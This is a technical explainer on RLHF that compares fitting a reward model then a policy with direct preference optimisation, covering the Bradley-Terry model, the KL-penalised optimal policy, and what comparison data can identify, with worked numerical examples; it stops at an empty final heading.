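# Estimating reward and policy together from human preference data in RLHF

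## What is estimated when a model is trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text will continue, which is not the same as answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for how good an answer is, but people can usually pick the better of two answers, and RLHF turns thousands of these choices into a training signal. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of what developers call post-training, alongside the imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

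RLHF involves estimating two unknowns: the *reward*, a number for each possible answer that represents how much people like it, and the *policy*, the trained model. Developers usually estimate the reward from human choices, then train the policy to score highly on that estimate. Some methods estimate both together. Whether that helps depends on what can be inferred from the data and how much data there is. Both approaches start from the same basic mathematics.

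### Prompts, responses and two kinds of data

A *prompt* $x$ is the text a user gives the model, and a *response* $y$ is the text the model returns. A *policy* $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a given prompt. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this simplification, called a contextual bandit. In this setting, a prompt arrives, the policy produces a response, the response receives a reward, and the next prompt does not depend on the last.

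Training begins from a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on *demonstration data*, which consist of prompts paired with responses written by experts. *Comparison data* consist of prompts with two responses each and a record of which response a person preferred. The preferred response is written $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous draft that apologizes and proposes a new deadline. The comparison pairs that draft with the advice to just say you were busy, and records that the labeller preferred the draft. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison doesn't necessarily show what a good answer looks like, because both responses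 may be poor, but comparisons are typically cheaper to collect.

The reward $r(x,y)$ appears in neither dataset. The theory assumes this hidden quantity to explain the choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the prompt as a covariate, the response as an outcome with a complicated structure, and the reward as a latent utility, the kind of unobserved score that economists have long fitted to consumers' choices.

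### How choices depend on rewards

Something has to connect the hidden rewards to the visible choices, and in nearly all of this literature it is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

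The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen with probability 1/2, and the choice becomes more predictable as the gap between their rewards widens. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward response is chosen. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities.

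Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. People prefer B to A with probability 0.73, and C to B with the same probability, because both gaps equal 1. They prefer C to A, a gap of 2, with probability 0.88. Even though the responses have a clear order, people choose the worse of two adjacent ones about a quarter of the time, and in the model this is ordinary variation in judgement.

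Zeng and colleagues trace the logistic curve to the economics of discrete choice. Suppose a person perceives each response's reward with some random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability of each choice is exactly logistic. A different distribution of errors would give a different curve, so the logistic form is a convenient and well-established modelling assumption, but nothing in the data guarantees it.

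Given $n$ comparisons, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that it assigns to the choices people actually made:

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The *maximum-likelihood* reward is the one that makes this sum largest. Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, the problem is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Developers of language models generally use a neural network instead. They take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number.

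Real labellers are about as noisy as the small example suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of its labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. If both labellers judged independently by the same rewards, and every pair of responses had the same reward gap, 73% agreement would imply a gap of roughly 1.6. Actual pairs vary a great deal, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

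The same team asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Zhu and colleagues also analyse the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns a probability to the whole ranking and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

### From a reward to the best policy

If the reward were known and nothing else mattered, the best policy would always give the response with the highest reward. Developers do not want that, partly because they never know the reward exactly. An estimate is most reliable for responses like those in the data, and a policy that strays far from them can score highly on the estimate's mistakes. A policy that gives one answer every time also loses all variety. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

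$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

The formula is for one prompt, and the full objective averages it over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

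The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the policy can give a response that the reference policy never would. The weight $\beta$, or *temperature*, sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full, and it takes only a few lines. First put the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$:

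$$J(\pi)=\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The numerator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not add up to one. Dividing by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a genuine policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting it back, the objective becomes

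$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. It is obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This argument assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a neural network of limited size may not be able to do.

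In the example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reverse of their order by reward, and let $\beta$ be 1. Multiplying these probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.79, gives an optimal policy of about (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), in which C, the best response, has the highest probability. Lowering the temperature $\beta$ to 0.5 concentrates the policy much more on C, at (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), and raising it to 2 makes the three probabilities almost equal, at (0.33, 0.32, 0.35).

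The exponential form of the optimal policy limits how far it can move from the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never raises or lowers the probability of any response by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The set of possible responses is therefore the same for both policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, since its best policy typically makes the same choice every time.

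The formula is exact but of little direct use for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which Zeng and colleagues cite for Meta's Llama 3, there are more than $10^{51}$ responses just ten tokens long. Developers instead approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. They sample responses from the current policy, score them and adjust the policy a little at a time. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment.

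### Measuring how far a policy falls short

*Regret* is how far a learned policy falls short of the best policy. Papers differ in which of two versions they mean, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines both. Without the penalty, regret is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve minus the learned policy's expected reward. With the penalty, it is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, which equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ averaged over prompts, as the last line of the derivation above shows. Both versions are calculated with the true reward, whatever estimate was used in training.

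The two can rank the same policies in opposite orders. For the three-response example:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Regret without penalty | Regret with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Optimal policy | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.64 |

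Always giving C is perfect by the first measure, which leaves out the penalty, but worse than no training at all by the second, which includes it. Zhu and colleagues use the first measure and study a policy of this kind, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Wu and colleagues use the second. A guarantee under one measure does not carry over to the other, which explains some apparent disagreements between papers. Nika and colleagues compare methods by the first measure, even though the methods aim at the penalised objective, so a shortfall remains even with unlimited data. In the example, this shortfall is 0.65 and comes entirely from staying near the reference policy.

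### The two-stage pipeline

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to people's choices between video clips, one or two seconds long, of Atari games and simulated robots. The policy trained on the reward estimate while it was still changing. Ouyang and colleagues applied this approach to OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained the model on demonstrations, then fitted a reward model, then used PPO against that reward model with a KL penalty, and this order became standard. They noted that the last two steps could be repeated with new comparisons, though most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations.

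Most theory strips this down to a single pass. The *two-stage pipeline* takes a fixed set of comparisons, finds the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$, and then maximises the penalised objective with $\hat r$ in place of the true reward. Statisticians call this a *plug-in estimator*: estimate the unknown quantity, then put the estimate into the formula as though it were the truth. If the second stage succeeds completely, the result is

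$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that, in the example, 100 people compare A with B and another 100 compare B with C. In the first group 73 choose B, as expected from the true rewards. In the second group 80 choose C, which is seven more than expected but within ordinary chance variation. The estimated gaps are the logarithms of the observed odds, 0.99 and 1.39, so the estimated rewards are 0, 0.99 and 2.38. The resulting policy is (0.14, 0.23, 0.62). The estimate of C's reward is too high by 0.38, yet the regret with the penalty counted is only about 0.02. Without the penalty the regret is 0.52, lower than the optimal policy's 0.65, because overestimating C's reward shifted the policy towards the response with the highest reward. Underestimating it would have shifted the policy away from that response.

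Each stage has its own objective. The likelihood in the first stage doesn't include the policy, so the reward model is fitted without regard to which responses the final policy will favour. The second stage receives a single reward function with no record of how many comparisons support each part of it, so it treats a reward based on ten choices the same as one based on 10,000. Separating the stages also makes it possible to train the policy on prompts without human labels. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then trained the policy on about 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

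### What "together" means

Estimating reward and policy together means solving a single objective that determines both. For comparison data, Zeng and colleagues search for the reward that best explains people's choices, while requiring the policy to be optimal for each candidate reward. The likelihood then depends on the policy through the closed-form solution above. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, goes further by dropping the separate reward model, since a policy and its reference policy already imply a reward.

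A joint method optimises the reward model and the policy for a single shared objective. Training both at the same time is not enough to meet this definition. Christiano and colleagues' system updated the two side by side, but it fitted the reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy to maximise the current reward, which are separate objectives. It therefore repeated the two-stage pipeline many times, with new data collected between rounds.

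## When does estimating reward and policy together differ from estimating them in turn?

When the only data is a fixed set of comparisons, estimating the reward and policy jointly often gives exactly the same answer as fitting the reward first and the policy afterwards. The likelihood of people's choices depends only on the reward, so requiring the policy to be optimal for that reward doesn't change which reward fits best.

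### The joint problem and how it splits

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the penalised objective with $r$ as the reward, and $\mathcal R$ for the *reward class*, the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. The general joint problem is

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;F(r,\pi_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_r=\arg\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi),$$

where $F$ measures how well the reward and its policy fit the data. This is a *bilevel problem*, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. To score a single candidate reward, one must first find its best policy.

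Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, build $F$ from two parts. One is the fit of the policy to demonstrations, with a weight $w$, and the other is the fit of the reward to comparisons:

$$F(r,\pi_r)=w\sum_{j}\log\pi_r(y_j\mid x_j)+\ell(r).$$

When $w$ is zero, only comparisons count. The objective becomes $\ell(r)$, the log-likelihood from the two-stage pipeline, which doesn't depend on the policy. The constraint still applies, but it doesn't rule out any reward, because every reward has a best policy. We can therefore solve the problem by finding the reward that maximises $\ell(r)$ and then computing its best policy, as in the two-stage pipeline.

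In the three-response example, the rewards 0, 0.99 and 2.38 for A, B and C gave the highest likelihood for the 200 comparisons. Some other reward might lead to a policy that the developers like better, but it would have a lower likelihood and so would not solve the joint problem.

This argument holds for any number of comparisons. It also holds whatever policies the model can represent, because limiting them affects only the search for the best policy, which comes after the reward is estimated. The direct method needs a separate argument because it has no reward model to estimate first.

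### Deriving the direct method

Rafailov and colleagues obtained direct preference optimization (DPO) by running the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log\pi_r(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_r(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x).$$

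The first term on the right is the *implied reward*. It is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it gives less often. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response.

For the fitted rewards in the example, with $\beta=1$, $Z$ is 3.47 and its logarithm is 1.25. The implied rewards of A, B and C are therefore −1.25, −0.25 and 1.14. Each is 1.25 below the fitted reward, so the gaps between responses do not change.

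Only those gaps enter the Bradley-Terry model. Subtracting the reward of $y_2$ from that of $y_1$ removes $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, which appears in both, and leaves

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

This cancellation makes the method practical because it removes the intractable sum $Z_r(x)$. The remaining terms need only the probabilities of the two responses in the comparison. The prompt-only term also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, so the method extends to full rankings.

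The last step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, such as a neural network with parameters $\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ and maximise the likelihood of the observed choices. With the sign reversed, this is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

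The requirement that the policy be optimal for the reward seems to have vanished, since $\pi_\theta$ can now be any policy the network can represent. In fact every such policy meets the requirement automatically, because it is optimal for its own implied reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

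which already sums to one. This works as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

The gradient of the loss shows what training does with each comparison. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implied reward, a single comparison contributes

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

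A step against this gradient raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The factor in front weights each comparison by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so all implied rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 1/2. As the model learns to predict a comparison, its weight falls. Training a separate reward model on the same data uses the same weighting formula, with the gradient of the reward in place of $\beta$ times the gradient of the log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that dropping the weight could make the language model's output degenerate.

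### Why both routes give the same policy

Let $\Pi$ be the *policy class*, the set of policies that the policy model can represent, and let $r_\pi$ be the implied reward of a policy $\pi$. Suppose that the reward class and the policy class match in the following sense. For every reward $r$ in $\mathcal R$ there is a policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ whose implied reward differs from it only by a prompt-only term,

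$$r(x,y)=r_\pi(x,y)+f(x),$$

and every policy in $\Pi$ has a partner in $\mathcal R$ in the same way. Suppose also that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that both routes solve their optimisation problems exactly.

Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel in the likelihood, so $\ell(r)=\ell(r_\pi)$ for any reward $r$ and its partner policy $\pi$. The maximum likelihood is therefore the same whether we search over rewards or policies. If $\hat r$ is the maximum-likelihood reward, its partner $\hat\pi$ minimises the DPO loss.

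It remains to check that the pipeline's second stage turns $\hat r$ into $\hat\pi$. The optimal policy for $\hat r$ is

$$\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_{\hat r}(x)}
=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}{Z_{\hat r}(x)}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\,e^{f(x)/\beta}
=\hat\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{f(x)/\beta}}{Z_{\hat r}(x)}.$$

The left-hand side and $\hat\pi$ both sum to one over responses, so the last fraction must equal one. The pipeline therefore returns $\hat\pi$, the same policy that the direct method returns. Since $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, a search restricted to $\Pi$ can find it.

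The example confirms this. People preferred B to A by 73 to 27, or odds of 2.70. DPO fits these odds exactly when the policy's ratio of B's probability to A's is 2.70 times the reference policy's ratio, 0.3/0.5, which gives 1.62. People preferred C to B at odds of 4, and the reference ratio is 0.2/0.3, so the ratio of C's probability to B's must be 2.67. The only policy with both ratios is (0.14, 0.23, 0.62), the same one the pipeline reached by estimating rewards first.

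Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and interpreted it geometrically. Fitting the reward moves from the data to the nearest preference model in the reward class, as measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning then moves to the nearest policy in the policy class, using KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order. When the classes match, the distance in the second step is zero. Their version defines the reward class by log-probabilities alone, without dividing by the reference policy, so it must also assume that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies. Measuring implied rewards relative to the reference policy, as above, makes that assumption unnecessary.

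The proof doesn't depend on the number of comparisons or the source of the responses. It requires both routes to use the Bradley-Terry model, but the model doesn't have to be correct. The equivalence therefore doesn't show whether the shared answer is good. With 20 comparisons, the two routes make the same errors, and if people's choices follow some other pattern, they fit the same wrong model.

### When several policies fit equally well

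Zeng and colleagues nevertheless state that DPO and the pipeline are not equivalent, and give a small example. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each of two responses and zero to a third. The data are a single comparison in which a person preferred the first response to the second. The DPO loss is as low as it can be whenever the second response has probability zero and the first has some positive probability, so the rest can go to the third, which isn't in the data. In the pipeline, any probability on the third response would make the KL penalty infinite, so the first response gets all the probability.

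The example depends on the zero in the reference policy, which the equivalence proof rules out. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of 1%, both routes would again have the same set of solutions. Nobody compared that response with anything, so the pipeline's likelihood doesn't determine its reward, and a high enough reward would justify any probability below one. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to every token, so exact zeros are unusual.

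The example still shows a practical weakness of DPO. When many policies fit the data equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions, and which one each method reaches depends on the details of training. A reward model usually gives an unfamiliar response a middling score, and the KL penalty then keeps that response rare. DPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so no term directly limits the probability of other responses.

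### A check with linear rewards

The equivalence is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numerical features of a prompt and response, and let

$$r_\eta(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y),\qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}.$$

The second expression defines a *log-linear policy*. Its implied reward is $\beta\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Up to that term, it equals the linear reward with weights $\eta=\beta\theta$, so the two classes correspond exactly.

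Either fit is then the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe. Writing $\Delta\phi_i$ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, the pipeline and the direct method respectively maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\eta^\top\Delta\phi_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i\big).$$

These are the same regression in different units, with $\hat\eta=\beta\hat\theta$. The pipeline's second stage divides $\hat\eta$ by $\beta$, which gives $\hat\theta$.

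Suppose A, B and C have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2. Every comparison in the example is then between responses one unit apart, and people chose the response with the higher value 153 times out of 200. The estimate is $\hat\eta=\log(153/47)=1.18$, and with $\beta=1$ both routes give the policy (0.14, 0.27, 0.59). The fit is imperfect, since the model predicts 76.5% for both pairs, while people chose the higher response 73% of the time for one pair and 80% for the other. The two routes still agree because the reward and the policy have the same limitation.

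### Four ways the equivalence breaks

Joint estimation can give a different answer when the policy affects the fit of the reward, or when the reward and policy models can't represent the same preferences. This happens in four ways:

1. The objective can include the value of the reward's best policy, so that among rewards that fit about equally well it favours those that promise less (a negative $\lambda$) or more (a positive one), with rewards measured against a fixed baseline: $\max_r\,\ell(r)+\lambda\max_\pi J_r(\pi)$.

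2. The likelihood can include demonstrations, whose probabilities depend on the policy: $\max_r\,\ell(r)+w\sum_j\log\pi_r(y_j\mid x_j)$ with $w>0$.

3. The policy can generate the responses that people compare, so that changing the reward changes the dataset $\mathcal D$: $\max_r\,\ell(r;\mathcal D(\pi_r))$.

4. The reward class can differ from the class of implied rewards by more than prompt-only terms, which separates the direct method from the pipeline: $\mathcal R\neq\{r_\pi+f:\pi\in\Pi\}$.

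The linear example illustrates the fourth case. Suppose the reward model can give each response its own score, but the policy must still be log-linear. The pipeline fits rewards of 0, 0.99 and 2.38, then finds the best log-linear policy for those rewards, which has $\theta=1.24$. DPO fits the log-linear policy directly to the comparisons and still gets $\theta=1.18$.

### Memory, sampling and ease of optimisation

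Even where the two routes have the same solution, they require different networks to reach it. A typical pipeline that uses PPO needs four: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a *value model*, which predicts the reward of a partly written response. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. Zeng and colleagues point out that the pipeline needs a value model only because it uses PPO. RLOO, an alternative to PPO, replaces the value model by sampling several responses to a prompt and comparing each one's reward with the average of the others.

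DPO also generates no text during training, which saves the computing time PPO needs to sample and score responses. Swamy and colleagues note that PPO's samples contain no new human judgements, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can also be hard to run well, which Rafailov and colleagues trace partly to the prompt-only term $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Subtracting this term from the reward would leave the best policy unchanged but could make the gradient estimates much less noisy. PPO has to approximate this correction, whereas the implied reward already includes it. In their test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Error in the estimated reward can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised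 the true reward imperfectly.

Comparisons on human preference data are less consistent. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Zeng and colleagues cite a later test on dialogue in which GPT-4 favoured PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with the rest tied. Both experiments changed the optimiser as well as whether a separate reward model was used, so neither isolates the effect of the reward model.

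Swamy and colleagues removed that difference by using DPO as the optimiser for both routes. They used Pythia language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, again on Reddit summaries. For the direct route, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model, then sampled 25 summaries per post and ran DPO on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. Both routes used the same settings and number of training steps. The route with a reward model scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of comparisons.

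If the reward and policy classes matched and optimisation were exact, there would be no gap, so at least one of those conditions failed. To test whether the extra generated samples had simply made optimisation easier, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts used for sampling, and performance barely improved. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a good reward is easier to learn than the corresponding policy, even when the two networks are the same size. Consistent with this, when they cut the task to two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, a further round of training with the reward model improved on DPO by only about one percentage point.

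## What can comparisons reveal about the reward and the best policy?

Collecting more comparisons reduces chance error, but some questions about the reward can't be answered with any number of comparisons. With unlimited data, we would know exactly how often people prefer one response to the other in every pair they compare. A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value of it is compatible with those frequencies. The reward itself is never identifiable from comparisons, but under the Bradley-Terry model, the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt usually are. The best policy depends on the reward only through those differences.

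### Adding a constant to the reward

In the three-response example, add 5 to the true rewards of A, B and C, so that 0, 1 and 2 become 5, 6 and 7. The gaps stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. The best policy doesn't change either. Each response's weight in the formula grows by a factor of $e^5$, their total grows by the same factor, and the probabilities remain (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). In general,

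$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2\mid x)}\,e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta},$$

so the gaps, the reference policy and the temperature determine the policy completely.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. So a score of 7 for a recipe and 2 for tax advice doesn't mean the recipe is the better answer.

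Analysts add a convention to get a single reward function. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response, which makes the maximum-likelihood reward unique. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the rewards average zero. In the example, the rewards are (0, 1, 2) with A as the reference response and (−1, 0, 1) with a zero mean. The direct method has its own convention, which gives the optimal policy implied rewards of (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97), and all three sets of rewards describe the same preferences.

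The choice of convention matters when the training objective includes the value of the best policy. Adding 5 to every reward raises that value by 5 without changing the likelihood, so an objective that increases with that value could grow without limit. Rewards in such objectives are therefore measured relative to a fixed baseline.

Rewards built from features have the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that affect reward differences. For example, the length of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the reward difference and its weight can't be estimated from comparisons.

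### Scale and temperature

Unlike adding a constant to every reward, multiplying the rewards by a constant changes the choice probabilities. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 would raise the probability that people choose B over A from 0.73 to 0.88, and the data would rule this out. We can determine the scale of the rewards because we assumed a known logistic link function, under which a reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the link is unknown, the choice frequencies alone don't determine the scale.

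The scale of the rewards is identifiable only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the better response, the data would reveal only the order of the rewards, not their size. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 would then fit as well as 0, 1 and 2, yet with $\beta=1$ the best policy gives C almost every time for the first set and about half the time for the second.

Real datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair, which shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. The reward model has to infer strength from similar comparisons. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds other evidence, such as how quickly a person answers, since faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. The method ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as a single annotator's answers, because some people are quicker than others. On synthetic data with simulated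 response times, it needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry fit.

Comparisons determine the reward gaps but contain no information about the temperature $\beta$. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how far the policy should move in response to those gaps. In the example, the best policies at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2 differ greatly, but all three correspond to the same predicted choices.

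### Which responses need to be linked

When the reward for each response to a prompt can vary independently of the others, the Bradley-Terry model identifies all the reward gaps if and only if comparisons link every pair of responses, either directly or through a chain of other responses. For example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

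If people compare only A and B, the reward of C could be anything. The best policy must give B 1.63 times the probability of A, but C's probability could be anywhere between zero and one. So these comparisons don't identify the policy either, and more comparisons of A with B wouldn't help.

A finite dataset has to meet a stricter condition. If B wins every comparison with A, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite reward maximises it. The estimate is finite and unique only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group.

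Language models would be far from meeting these conditions if every response had its own free reward, because a typical prompt has a handful of compared responses and a vast number that nobody has seen. Learning becomes possible when rewards depend on features that responses share. Suppose the reward is a weight times a single feature, which equals 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. If comparing A with B shows that the weight is 1, C's reward must be 2 above A's, although nobody has judged C. With several features, the compared responses have to differ in enough independent ways. If they differ in length but never in politeness, the data can't determine the weight on politeness. Extrapolating to unseen responses this way fails if the features don't describe people's preferences well.

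Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity that covers both situations. It considers every two candidate rewards $f$ and $g$ and takes the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{mean squared difference between the gaps of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the responses of interest, within each prompt}}.$$

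If the measure is zero, two rewards can match on the compared pairs and still differ on the responses that matter. With free rewards, the measure equals the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is positive exactly when the graph is connected. With linear features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. When the measure is positive but close to zero, the reward is identifiable in principle, but estimating it takes more data.

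The measure can also be calculated for real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from Llama 3.1. They tested all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (×10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Accuracy |
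|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which emphasise safety, gave the least accurate models. SHP did better despite having the smallest reward gaps. But connectivity doesn't predict the full order of the datasets by accuracy, and the four differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low and could still be poor when it was high.

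### The response nobody has seen

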